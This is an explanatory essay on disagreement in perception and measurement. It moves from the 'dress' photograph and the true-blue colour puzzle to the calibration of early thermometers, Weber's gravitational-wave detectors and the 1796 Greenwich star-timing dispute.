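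The water in the basin feels different to each hand because the hands were in water of different temperatures beforehand. The people looking at the photograph had not prepared their eyes, and those who shared a screen received much the same light.

In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe the dress in their own words. 57% said blue and black, 30% white and gold, 11% blue and brown, and 2% something else. The 313 people who had never seen the picture gave similar answers. The researchers also asked people to pick matching colours from a full range, to check whether they saw different colours or only used different words. People who called the dress white chose whiter matches for the same blue pixels than people who called it blue.

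Two larger online surveys found the opposite majority. Wallisch (2017) reports in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* that, of 8,084 people surveyed in 2015, 59% had seen white and gold and 27% black and blue. Among 5,333 people a year later, the figures were 56% and 31%. One likely reason for the reversal is that Wallisch asked what people remembered seeing first, while Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked what they saw during the test. In Wallisch's first survey, most people whose perception had changed had switched from white and gold to black and blue. Larger versions of the image also produced more reports of white and gold. Neither survey used a random sample of the public, so the exact percentages mean little, but both found a deep split.

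### One patch of light, two possible dresses

The light that reaches the eye from a surface is roughly the illumination multiplied by the surface's reflectance, the fraction of light that it sends back. If that light measures 0.3, the illumination could be 0.6 and the reflectance 0.5, or the illumination could be 1.0 and the reflectance 0.3. The surface could be lighter and in dim light, or darker and in bright light. Like the grocery bill, this problem is underdetermined because one number is known and two are unknown.

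Colour requires the same calculation at several wavelengths. The eye has three types of cone cell, and Byrne, in *Is Snow White?*, explains that one cone's response carries very little information about wavelength, so the brain has to compare the responses of different types. Two bands of wavelength are enough to show what can happen with the dress. The table below uses invented amounts of light in arbitrary units. The first number in each pair is for short wavelengths, which look bluish, and the second is for long ones, which look yellowish or red.

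| Part of the dress | Light reaching the eye | Reflectance if the lighting is dim and bluish (0.6, 0.4) | Reflectance if the lighting is bright and yellowish (0.9, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.75, 0.75: white | 0.50, 0.25: blue |
| Lace | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.45: gold | 0.13, 0.15: nearly black |

Both columns reproduce the light exactly. Looking at more of the dress would not help, because any assumed lighting fits every patch as long as no reflectance comes out above 1. A reference case, such as a patch of known reflectance, would help a great deal. Suppose a sheet of paper that reflects 90% of all light hung beside the dress and sent back 0.54 and 0.36. Dividing by 0.9 gives lighting of 0.6 and 0.4, so the dress would be white and gold.

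Colour constancy is possible because most scenes contain enough clues to the lighting. According to Witzel, Racey and O’Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of “the dress”*, the photograph is unusual because its clues support two complete interpretations. The background seems to be in yellowish light, but the dress could be in the same light or in a bluish shadow. The dress's colours also vary along the blue-to-yellow range of daylight, where people are especially unsure of their estimates. When other researchers shifted the picture's colours away from that range, everyone saw similar colours and could all see the body of the dress as pink.

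### The evidence that viewers assume different lighting

If the light fits both dresses, something else must determine which one a person sees. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues proposed that it is the person's assumption about the lighting. People who assume a bluish light, such as skylight, discount the blue and see white and gold, while people who assume a yellowish light, such as an old-fashioned bulb's, discount the yellow and see blue and black.

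Wallisch tested this by asking people whether they thought the dress was in shadow. Shadows are bluish, so the proposal predicts that those who said yes would report white and gold more often. He found this difference and estimated it at about 20% in the first survey and 40% in the second. But the colours people saw may have led them to believe the dress was in shadow. Someone who sees a white dress with a bluish tinge has a good reason to conclude that it is in shadow, whatever made it look white.

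Experiments that change the assumed lighting are better evidence. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress into a scene and tinted everything in it, including the skin of the model who wore it. Most viewers then saw white and gold under the bluish tint and blue and black under the yellowish one. Witzel and colleagues left the photograph unaltered and had 31 people adjust a disc on a monitor to match the dress, and later to match the light they thought was falling on it. The bluer the light a person chose, the less blue the dress looked to them. In another experiment, they suggested one interpretation or the other before people saw the picture, which influenced the colours people saw. Those colours cannot have caused the assumption, because the assumption came first.

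In *#TheDress*, Hesslinger and Carbon (2016) scrambled the image, which removed much of the information about lighting. The difference between 24 white-gold viewers and 24 blue-black viewers shrank.

It is much less clear why people who receive no hint make different assumptions. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggested that this might come from a lifetime of exposure to different light. Early risers see more daylight, and people who stay up late see more artificial light. Wallisch asked respondents whether they were "larks" or "owls", and found that the more strongly people identified as larks, the more likely they were to have seen white and gold. The result held in both surveys, and owls were also more likely to assume that the light was artificial. But the effect is small. Wallisch calls it subtle in Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw “The Dress” Differently* (2017),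 and says he is a fairly extreme owl who at first saw the dress as strongly white and gold.

Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, looked for the same link in a laboratory and found none, but only 46 people returned their questionnaire on sleep habits. A subtle effect would usually go unnoticed in a group that small, so their result is only slight evidence against Wallisch. A more serious worry is that sleep habits are a very indirect measure of the light a person has seen, which Wallisch did not measure. Witzel and colleagues doubt that lifelong differences are needed. They think people may just happen to interpret this one picture differently.

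Other researchers have looked for the cause in the eye. Rabin and colleagues (2016), in *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, found that people with denser yellow pigment over the centre of the retina were more likely to see white and gold. Wallisch considers that effect too small to explain the whole split, but the difference he found between larks and owls is arguably too small as well.

In 2017 Wallisch conceded that nobody had managed to design another picture that divided people as much, which suggested that researchers did not fully understand the first one. *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks* (Wallisch and Karlovich, 2019) describes how he and a colleague then created such pictures. They photographed pink plastic clogs in green light, which they adjusted until the light reflected from the shoes was close to grey. The model also wore white socks, which looked greenish. Wallisch and Karlovich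 predicted that people who thought the socks were white would use them to work out the lighting, as with the sheet of paper, while others would think the socks really were greenish. They tested this on 5,762 people. In ordinary light, about 98% of those who answered agreed on the colour of the shoes. In one of the green-lit pictures, 40% saw green shoes, and more than 10% saw each of pink, grey and beige. People's beliefs about the socks helped to predict which colour the shoes looked to them. This supports the theory more strongly than another explanation of the dress would have, because the theory came before the disagreement it was used to produce.

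### Whether perceiving is a kind of reasoning

In the 1860s the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as "unconscious inference". Many later researchers have expressed this idea in terms of Bayes' theorem. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues, for example, describe a perceived colour as the visual system's best guess, given the sense data and an internal model of the world.

The odds form of the theorem shows how such a guess could divide people so sharply. Suppose the two kinds of lighting fit the photograph equally well, so that the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing the picture leaves the odds unchanged. If one person's experience favours bluish light by 52 to 48 and another's favours yellowish light by the same margin, their odds will differ just as much after they see the picture. If each of them also sees only the likelier of the two dresses, the first sees white and gold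 and the second sees blue and black. Wallisch suggests that the dress flips back and forth for around 1% of people because their assumptions are almost exactly balanced.

There is a good case for calling colour perception "inference". The colours people see depend on the light reaching the eye and on an assumption about the lighting, just as a conclusion depends on its premises. When the clues to the lighting change, the perceived colours shift as a careful reasoner's answer would. People who see white and gold also make the kind of mistake that follows from a false assumption, since their answer would be correct if the dress really were in bluish shadow.

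But a person who reasons can usually state the premises and withdraw the conclusion if one turns out to be false. Most viewers did not know they had assumed anything about the lighting. Bleasdale's partner knew what the dress looked like and still saw white and gold. Knowledge may have some influence, since the few people in Wallisch's surveys who already knew the true colours were more likely to see them. Even so, a viewer cannot decide to see the other colours the way a cook can decide to subtract the weight of a bowl.

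Many cameras correct for the colour of the light with a calculation much like the one in the table, and nobody thinks a camera has reasons for its results. So a process can have the structure of an inference without anyone reasoning. Helmholtz's phrase describes the problem the visual system solves, and explains why someone with healthy eyes can misjudge a colour. It doesn't follow that a person who sees a white dress has weighed any evidence.

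The person may start to reason afterwards, for instance on discovering that a friend sees a blue dress. A vote wouldn't settle the dress's real colours, because a white dress in shadow that produced exactly the same pixels would divide viewers in exactly the same way. Someone would have to look at the dress in good light or measure it. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, report measurements showing that the real dress had a bluish body, as in the photograph, but that its lace was black where the photograph is brownish. The people who saw blue and black were right about the dress, and the majority in Wallisch's surveys were wrong. The 11% who told Lafer-Sousa and colleagues that it was blue and brown described the pixels fairly well.

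### The puzzle of true blue

Inspecting an object does not always settle a disagreement about its colour. In 2006 the philosopher Michael Tye described two people, John and Jane, who look at the same coloured chip in the same good light. To John it looks "true blue", with no trace of any other colour. To Jane it looks blue with a tinge of green. Both pass the standard tests of colour vision. Disagreements like this are common, and people also disagree about which shade is pure green.

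Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin explain in *True Colors* that either both people see the chip accurately, neither does, or only one does. Tye rejects the first possibility because nothing can be both pure blue and greenish blue. Others accept it by treating colour as relative to the perceiver, as some treat warmth. Tye finds it implausible that neither person is right, although Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, suspect that most colour scientists believe no physical object is coloured. That leaves the view that either John or Jane is mistaken.

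Tye then has to explain how a person with normal vision, in good light, can be wrong. He considers whether John's or Jane's visual system is not working as evolution designed it to, but doubts that evolution settled on one exact background and one exact kind of lighting. He prefers to say that evolution equipped people to detect broad colours, such as blue, but not to detect exact shades reliably. John and Jane are both right that the chip is blue. Tye says that God knows which of them is right about the shade, but that we may never find out.

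Cohen and colleagues object that normal observers also disagree about broad colours. They cite an experiment in which people sorted 34 samples into eight colour categories. Seven samples were labelled blue by at least one person, but only two of these reached 80% agreement, and all seven were also put into another category by at least one person. Tye replied that a person who sees an orange surface as red misses its yellowness but sees nothing that isn't there. In *The Truth about “The Truth about True Blue”* (2007), Cohen and colleagues answer that someone who misses the yellowness of things is not a reliable detector of yellowness, or of orange. This seems right, and it removes the guarantee of accuracy that Tye wanted for broad colours.

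Byrne and Hilbert (2007), in *Truest blue*, think there was never a puzzle. If the chip is pure blue, it is not greenish blue, so Jane misperceives it, and people make small mistakes like this all the time. They accept that we may never find out which chips are pure blue. Some opponents say that a claim nobody can test is meaningless, but Byrne and Hilbert dismiss this as a "tune from Old Vienna", a reference to the Vienna Circle, whose members tied meaning to testing. They are entitled to dismiss it, since the past contains many facts that nobody will ever recover.

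Cohen and colleagues have a better objection, which doesn't depend on what anyone can know. They ask what makes John's experience the accurate one, if it is. Byrne and Hilbert answer that the two experiences represent the chip in incompatible ways, and that at most one of them matches the chip. This is like asking what makes one of two kitchen scales accurate and being told that it shows the right weight. We can say more about scales, because we can check them against standard weights.

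No such standard exists for pure blue. An instrument can measure how much light of each wavelength the chip reflects, and John and Jane can both accept the result. That measurement would have settled the argument about the dress, where the missing fact was a reflectance. John and Jane would still disagree about the chip, because the instrument does not show at which reading pure blue begins. Someone would have to calibrate it with chips already known to be pure blue, and John and Jane would choose different chips.

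Cutter, in *Unknowable Color Facts*, considers how a complete theory of how brain states represent the world could settle whether John or Jane is right. The theory would imply which reflectance each of their experiences represents, and measuring the chip would then show whose was accurate. Cohen has argued that people would find such a theory as controversial as its verdict. Cutter thinks that they might come to trust it if it were simple and gave the right answers in all undisputed cases, though he concedes that getting one would take a major breakthrough. He also argues that every major theory on which objects are coloured, including those on which John and Jane are both right, leaves some facts about colour unknowable. If so, unknowable facts are no reason to prefer those theories to Byrne and Hilbert's, but the question of what makes one experience accurate still needs an answer. Triplett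 (2007), in *Tye's Missing Shade of Blue*, avoids that question by concluding that, if colours are objective features of things, pure hues do not exist. The chip would then be blue, and neither John nor Jane would be right about whether it was purely blue.

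## The first thermometers and the problem of checking them

The makers of the first thermometers had much the same problem as anyone trying to calibrate an instrument for pure blue. They wanted something that measured heat better than a hand does, but they had no better instrument to check it against. In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they and their successors dealt with this problem.

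A simple thermometer is a glass bulb of liquid with a narrow tube on top. As the liquid warms, it expands and rises in the tube. The liquid's height is the indication, and the temperature is the target.

### Looking for fixed points

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. The makers needed a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature, so that people in different towns could mark their thermometers alike. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, lists more than twenty proposals, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, human blood, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. Halley suggested a deep pit, which the 1810 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica dismissed as inconvenient.

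People can test whether a proposed point is really fixed without a thermometer by using a thermoscope, a bulb and tube with no scale, which shows that one thing is warmer than another but not by how much. If the liquid returns to the same scratch on the glass whenever the bulb is in melting ice, then melting ice is a good candidate. People had reason to trust the thermoscope because the liquid usually rose when they moved the bulb to something that felt hotter. Sherry (2011) argues that the difference between thermoscopes and true thermometers became clear only through the work of the chemist Joseph Black, around 1760.

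The temperature of boiling water varies, which complicated its use as an upper fixed point. It depends partly on air pressure, so a committee that the Royal Society formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc found that water can also get much hotter before it boils if the air normally dissolved in it is removed. To remove the air, he shook a flask of water for four weeks, holding it while he read, wrote, ate and went for walks. The water then boiled at 112.2 degrees Celsius. In 1812 the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100.000 degrees in a metal vessel and at 101.232 in a glass one. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated water to 200 degrees.

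These men showed that boiling water has no fixed temperature, using thermometers whose upper mark had itself been set in boiling water. These thermometers were good enough for the purpose because a mark made with ordinary water in an ordinary pot is right to within a degree or two, which is accurate enough to reveal an excess of twelve degrees. People could then use them to find a better mark. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the bulb in the steam instead of the water, and in 1842 François Marcet confirmed that the temperature of steam was much steadier. When his water was above 105 degrees, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100.

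Even steam was not perfectly reliable. Around 1880 John Aitken found that in dust-free air, steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing. Chang concludes that luck was part of why the steam point had seemed fixed, since ordinary air is dusty and nobody had thought to filter it.

### Thermometers that agree only at both ends

Suppose a maker now has two good marks, for melting ice and for steam, and divides the space between them into 100 equal parts. These equal divisions are accurate only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. The NYU slides reproduce Chang's comparison of three thermometers made in this way, each with a different liquid.

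| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers are correct at the fixed points because they were calibrated there. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, so at most one of these liquids expands evenly. Water is an especially bad choice because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees, so a water thermometer can stand at the same height at two different temperatures.

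To find out which liquid expands evenly, an observer would have to plot its height against the true temperature, which is what the thermometer is supposed to provide. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "having to do with laws"). An observer infers a quantity *X* from a visible quantity *Y* using a law that connects them, but testing that law seems to require already knowing *X*.

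Some philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by denying that there is anything to find out. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that the operations that measure a quantity define it. On that view, mercury and alcohol thermometers measure two different quantities, and neither is wrong. Ernst Mach thought that people must choose a liquid. Until they do, he held, there is no fact about whether the step from 20 to 30 degrees equals the step from 70 to 80 (Tal, 2013, *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*). Bridgman's proposal makes error impossible, so it also makes it impossible to improve a thermometer. Mach's is harder to dismiss, but the scientists who had to choose between mercury, alcohol and air did not treat the choice as arbitrary.

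### De Luc mixes hot and cold water

De Luc thought he could produce a known temperature without a thermometer. Equal amounts of water at the boiling point and water at the freezing point, mixed in a vessel that loses no heat, should end up exactly halfway between the two. De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80, so halfway was 40. In such a mixture, a thermometer filled with mercury read 38.6, one with olive oil 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. He compared mercury's readings with calculated temperatures all the way up the scale and found that they stayed close. In 1772 he wrote, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!"

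De Luc's calculation assumes that a given amount of water needs the same heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. Suppose instead that it needs 1.02 units of heat per degree above the temperature of the mixture and 1.00 below. On the Celsius scale, the hot water then gives up 1.02 × (100 − *t*) units as it cools to the final temperature *t*, and an equal amount of cold water takes in 1.00 × *t*. These are equal when *t* is about 50.5. A perfect thermometer would read 50.5, but De Luc would have judged it inaccurate because he expected 50.

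Measuring how much heat water needs for each degree required an accurate thermometer, but De Luc's experiment was supposed to show which thermometer was accurate. Theory did not help, because the theories disagreed. Most scientists then thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. John Dalton noticed that the total volume falls slightly when hot and cold water mix. He inferred that the mixture had less room for caloric, which would raise its temperature above De Luc's figure. René-Just Haüy argued from a different version of the theory that the temperature should be below De Luc's figure.

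Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to argue for the air thermometer instead. He supposed that the pressure *P* of a gas is proportional to ρ²*c*², where ρ is its density and *c* is the free caloric in each molecule, and that the temperature *T* is proportional to ρ*c*². Dividing the first relation by the second shows that *P* is proportional to ρ*T*. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas therefore increases in proportion to its temperature, so air expands evenly. This conclusion is very nearly right even though caloric does not exist, which is a reason to be careful about treating a correct result as proof of the theory behind it. At the time, nobody could check Laplace's assumptions about the forces between particles of caloric.

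### Regnault compares thermometers of the same type

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set out to choose a thermometer without relying on any theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a test he called comparability. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them must be wrong.

Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed to agree above 100 degrees. Glass also expands when heated, which affects the height of the mercury. The thermometers all agreed at 100 degrees, but when his air thermometer read 250, they ranged from 250.05 to 253.00. At 350 on the air thermometer, one made with crystal glass read 360.50 and one made with ordinary glass read 354.00.

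Regnault's air thermometers held air in a bulb, and the user inferred the temperature from its pressure. Regnault filled two of them to different densities, so that at the freezing point the pressure was 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. At about 340 degrees, their readings differed by only 0.29 degrees. The agreement did not extend to all gases, since readings from air and sulfuric acid gas were almost three degrees apart at about 320 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

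De Luc needed to assume that mixing conserves heat and that water always takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. Regnault needed to assume little more than what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. No experiment could prove this principle, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure anything without assuming it.

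In one apparent lapse, Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to find the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this, arguing that the tubes held little air and that mercury thermometers worked well at the moderate temperatures there. Besides, the final test was whether the completed air thermometers agreed with each other, however Regnault had obtained their readings.

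The test could have failed to produce a winner, because several types of thermometer might have passed while disagreeing with each other, or none might have passed. Passing also doesn't prove that a thermometer is accurate. If air expanded unevenly, and in the same way at every density, two air thermometers could agree and both be wrong, just as sixteen weighings could agree if they all included the same forgotten bowl. According to the NYU slides, Regnault's work did not establish that air expands evenly. The 1860 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica gives his figures for mercury, which expands slightly more over each successive interval of 180 degrees Fahrenheit. These figures don't settle the old question about mercury directly, because determining where each interval ended required another thermometer.

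*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) highlights Chang's point that Regnault could always have varied something more, so at some stage he had to judge that the agreement was good enough. He had grounds for this judgement because he had tried hard to make the air thermometers disagree.

### Kelvin's scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was dissatisfied with a scale that depended on the behaviour of one substance. In 1848 he proposed defining temperature using the theory of heat engines, which take in heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and give out the rest to something cold. In the version he later adopted, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine running between them takes in to the heat it gives out. The theory implies that this ratio is the same whether the engine contains air, steam or anything else.

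In modern figures, an ideal engine running between the steam point and the ice point gives out 100 units of heat for every 136.6 it takes in. The two temperatures therefore have a ratio of 1.366. If the difference between them is set at 100 degrees, the ice point is about 273 and the steam point about 373.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson still needed a way to connect the definition with real thermometers. An ideal gas would expand exactly in proportion to temperature on his scale, so he had to find out how far air departs from an ideal gas. He and James Joule forced air and other gases through a porous plug. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature it went in, but air came out slightly cooler, and they could use this cooling to work out small corrections to the air thermometer.

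They measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the method was still circular, but the circularity did much less harm. If the correction at some temperature is 0.1 of a degree and the thermometer used to find it has degrees that are 1% too large, the correction will be wrong by about 0.001 of a degree. The experimenter can then repeat the measurement with the corrected thermometer to reduce the error further.

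### Truth or only coherence

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. For temperature, the first standard was the feeling of hot and cold. Thermoscopes came next, then thermometers with numbers, then thermometers whose boiling point was set using steam instead of boiling water. Each standard had to agree with the previous one in most cases, though not all, or people would have had no reason to think it measured the same thing. For example, a cave feels cooler in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer, and people came to trust the thermoscope.

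It is less clear what makes the later standards better. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, quotes Chang as saying that we must "look away from truth" to make sense of this progress. Nobody can compare a thermometer reading directly with the temperature itself. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen likewise says that such a comparison would require an impossible, godlike view. Scientists can instead check whether their readings, instruments and theories fit together better than before.

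A set of beliefs can fit together and still be false. Isaac replies that measurement involves more than coherence. Once scientists use numbers, they cannot reduce the distance between two readings by redefining a word, and repeated readings will get closer together only if what they are measuring is stable. He also gives weight to agreement between methods that rely on different theories. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin and Robert Millikan both determined Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Perrin studied the jiggling of small particles in a liquid, while Millikan measured the electric charge on drops of oil and treated any such jiggling as a nuisance. Isaac concludes that successful measurements truly represent fixed points in the world, meaning stable features at definite distances from each other on a scale. Measurements could still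 represent these points even if scientists changed their minds about what temperature is.

The argument from agreement is the stronger of the two.

An extremely precise alcohol thermometer can still read 44 degrees in a lukewarm bath where a mercury one reads 50. Its precision shows that something in the bath is stable, but not where the bath's temperature lies between freezing and boiling. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is better evidence of that. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang thinks that each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Such agreement is a strength only to the extent that the methods do not share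 a fault.

Coherence among readings can be evidence that they are true, even though nobody can compare a reading with the truth directly. Whether Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed did not depend on what he wanted. Chang is right that no stage of the process guarantees the next, but the later scales may still be closer to the facts.

### Calibration as building a model

Doctors measure body temperature with a thermometer under the tongue or with an infrared device pointed at the forehead. The two work differently, so someone has to establish that they measure the same thing. In *Calibration* (2017), the philosopher Eran Tal gives an account of how people do this. He argues that to calibrate an instrument is to build a model of the measuring process, derive predictions from it and test them.

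A model of a mercury thermometer might account for the expansion of the mercury and the glass, and for mercury in the stem that may be cooler than mercury in the bulb. It predicts what the thermometer will read at each temperature. The person calibrating the thermometer compares these predictions with actual readings, often alongside a second instrument that has its own model, and adjusts the models until the corrected results agree to within the models' uncertainty. They can then run the finished model backwards to convert a new reading into a temperature.

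Regnault's crystal-glass mercury thermometer read 360.50 where his ordinary-glass one read 354.00, and he took such differences as a reason to give up mercury at high temperatures. On Tal's account, however, the raw readings do not have to agree. If a maker knows how each kind of glass expands, both readings may lead to the same corrected temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar answer to the worry that one cannot use a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated. The experimenter can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not depend on thermal expansion.

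Tal also denies that calibration requires a measurement standard. For example, timekeepers calculate world time as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and no single clock defines it from day to day. Clocks that have stayed close to earlier averages get more weight.

But a model-builder who corrects two thermometers until they agree has already assumed that they measure the same quantity. Otherwise the difference between 44 and 50 would not be an error to correct. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, sets out Tal's three conditions for success: the models treat both instruments as measuring the same quantity, the known systematic errors have been removed, and the corrected results agree. Tal holds that nobody can establish any one of these without relying on the other two.

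Jalloh is most worried about new instruments that go beyond the range of old ones. Mercury freezes at about −39°C. A new thermometer may agree with mercury at every temperature above that and still be wrong at −100°C, where it can't be compared with mercury. He proposes an independent check using dimensions, which are the basic kinds of quantity that enter into a measurement, such as length, mass and time. If the models of two instruments assign different dimensions to their targets, the instruments cannot be measuring the same thing. This can rule out some mistakes, but passing the check proves little by itself, because different quantities can have the same dimensions, as energy and torque do.

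### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

Thermometer makers could start by feeling roughly how hot or cold something was. Physicists looking for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity, had nothing comparable to start with. In the 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber built detectors from large aluminium cylinders, which a passing wave should cause to vibrate very slightly. Heat and traffic also make a cylinder vibrate, so Weber looked for vibrations that occurred at the same moment in two detectors far apart. From 1969 he reported detecting waves far more often than theorists expected. Other groups built their own detectors and found none.

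The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and described their problem in *Changing Order* (1985). Finding out whether strong gravitational waves reach the Earth requires a good detector, and a good detector is one that gets the right result. But the right result depends on whether the waves are there, which is what the detector was meant to establish. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. In his view, experiments alone cannot break it. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises his claim as saying that the regress is ended by an agreement that comes essentially from outside the experimental procedures.

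The regress does not always arise. Collins had also studied scientists building a type of laser, who were never in doubt about whether one was working because they could see what the beam did. Weber's detectors gave no such sign, so a physicist who found nothing might conclude either that there were no waves or that he lacked Weber's skill. Collins's web page at Cardiff University describes the published negative results as essentially ambivalent. The dispute never ended for Weber and his supporters, but the page says it ended for most physicists around 1975 because some of them, beginning with Richard Garwin, interpreted those results forthrightly.

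Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the critics had calibrated their detectors. They used an electric force to give the cylinder a small push of known energy, and checked whether the apparatus registered it. They could do this without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. The critics' way of processing the data picked up these pushes better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might produce a different kind of signal, which his method was better at finding. But some of the critics tried his method on their own data and still found nothing.

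Franklin also points to errors in Weber's work that were unrelated to detector sensitivity. In Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, he recalls that Weber had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been taken four hours apart. Weber had accidentally run a null test on his own analysis, and it found coincidences that no wave could have caused. Franklin judges the critics' results far more credible than Weber's.

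Collins answers that calibration depends on treating the electric push as a substitute for a gravitational wave, which is open to question. On another Cardiff University page, he says that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the electrical calibration. He could also have rejected calibrations that used gravity itself, in which experimenters moved heavy objects near the cylinder, because the pull of a nearby object is not a wave from a distant one. *Calibration* (Soler, Wieber and colleagues, 2013) describes a better option that astronomers often have, which is to calibrate instruments on celestial objects whose properties are already well known. In the 1970s nobody knew of a gravitational wave source that could be used this way.

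Franklin does escape the circle as Collins first describes it, because a detector can be tested without asking whether it finds gravitational waves. The test still depends on the assumption that the cylinder responds to a wave much as it responds to a push, and Duhem said that one can always give up an assumption of this kind to save a hypothesis. But anyone who defends Weber by giving it up has to suppose that the waves shake Weber's cylinders but not his critics', that they do so in a way no known push can imitate, and that the finding from data four hours apart was an unrelated accident. Collins is right that logic does not forbid this defense, but that does not show that only social agreement stood in its way.

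His argument is more persuasive about how much each negative result added to the others. Suppose each of six detectors had an even chance of missing real waves. If their faults were independent, the chance that all six would miss them would be 1 in 64. If they all relied on the same mistaken idea of what a wave does to a cylinder, it would still be 1 in 2. The calibrations and the null test are therefore better evidence against Weber than a count of the laboratories that found nothing.

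Physicists eventually detected a signal they could check in another way. In August 2017, detectors that use lasers instead of cylinders registered a gravitational wave from two colliding neutron stars, and about two seconds later a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays. Telescopes then found the fading light of the collision in the part of the sky the wave had come from.

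## Observers who disagreed: star timings and N-rays

Two people who look at the same mercury thermometer will usually read the same number, even if neither trusts the thermometer. Eighteenth-century astronomers, however, timed the stars by eye and ear. The measurement depended partly on the observer's judgment, so two observers could give different times for the same event.

In January 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for timing stars about 0.8 seconds later than he did. A little over a century later, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, and dozens of people said they could see its effects, although the radiation did not exist.

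### Timing a star by eye and ear

Maskelyne and Kinnebrook wanted to know when a star crossed the meridian, the north-south line through the point overhead. Their telescope at Greenwich had five vertical wires in its field of view, and the middle one marked the meridian. As the Earth turned, a star drifted from one wire to the next in about 40 seconds.

Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, explain how an observer timed a star crossing the wires. As the star approached a wire, he checked a clock that ticked once a second, then counted the ticks by ear while watching the star. He noted the star's distance from the wire at the last tick before it crossed and at the first tick after. If it was three units short of the wire at tick 14 and two units past it at tick 15, it had crossed three-fifths of the way through that second, at 14.6 seconds. He did this at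 all five wires and combined the results.

Maskelyne believed the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. Greenwich used these timings to keep its clock correct, and navigators' longitudes depended on the clock. In 0.8 seconds, a point on the equator moves about 370 metres. Maskelyne concluded that Kinnebrook had fallen into "some irregular and confused method of his own".

Maskelyne may have had other motives for dismissing Kinnebrook. Kinnebrook's letters home describe a wire he broke in the telescope, Maskelyne's displeasure at his writing to the astronomer William Herschel about a comet, and pressure to marry a woman Maskelyne recommended. Kinnebrook declined, and within a fortnight of reporting this he had lost his job. Mollon and Perkins still think the stated reason was sound. By the autumn of 1795 Kinnebrook was rounding most of his times, and the intervals between his timings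 at successive wires had a typical standard deviation of 461 milliseconds, compared with 269 for Maskelyne in May 1794.

Careless rounding does not explain why he was late, because rounding to the nearest second moves a reading by half a second at most, and about as often forwards as backwards. Switching attention between the clock and the star may explain part of the delay. Each switch takes around 300 milliseconds, so two observers who switched in opposite directions could differ by perhaps twice that.

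### A difference between two observers

Maskelyne assumed that the error was Kinnebrook's. Suppose that he timed a crossing at 14.0 seconds and Kinnebrook timed it at 14.8. If *t* is the true time, and *m* and *k* are the two men's errors, then:

14.0 = *t* + *m*

14.8 = *t* + *k*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *k* − *m* = 0.8. The true time cancels, so the comparison cannot show how to divide the 0.8 seconds between the two men.

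| True time | Maskelyne | Kinnebrook |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0 | correct | 0.8 late |
| 14.4 | 0.4 early | 0.4 late |
| 14.8 | 0.8 early | correct |

Every row fits both readings. A third observer would not help, because he would bring one more reading and one more unknown error.

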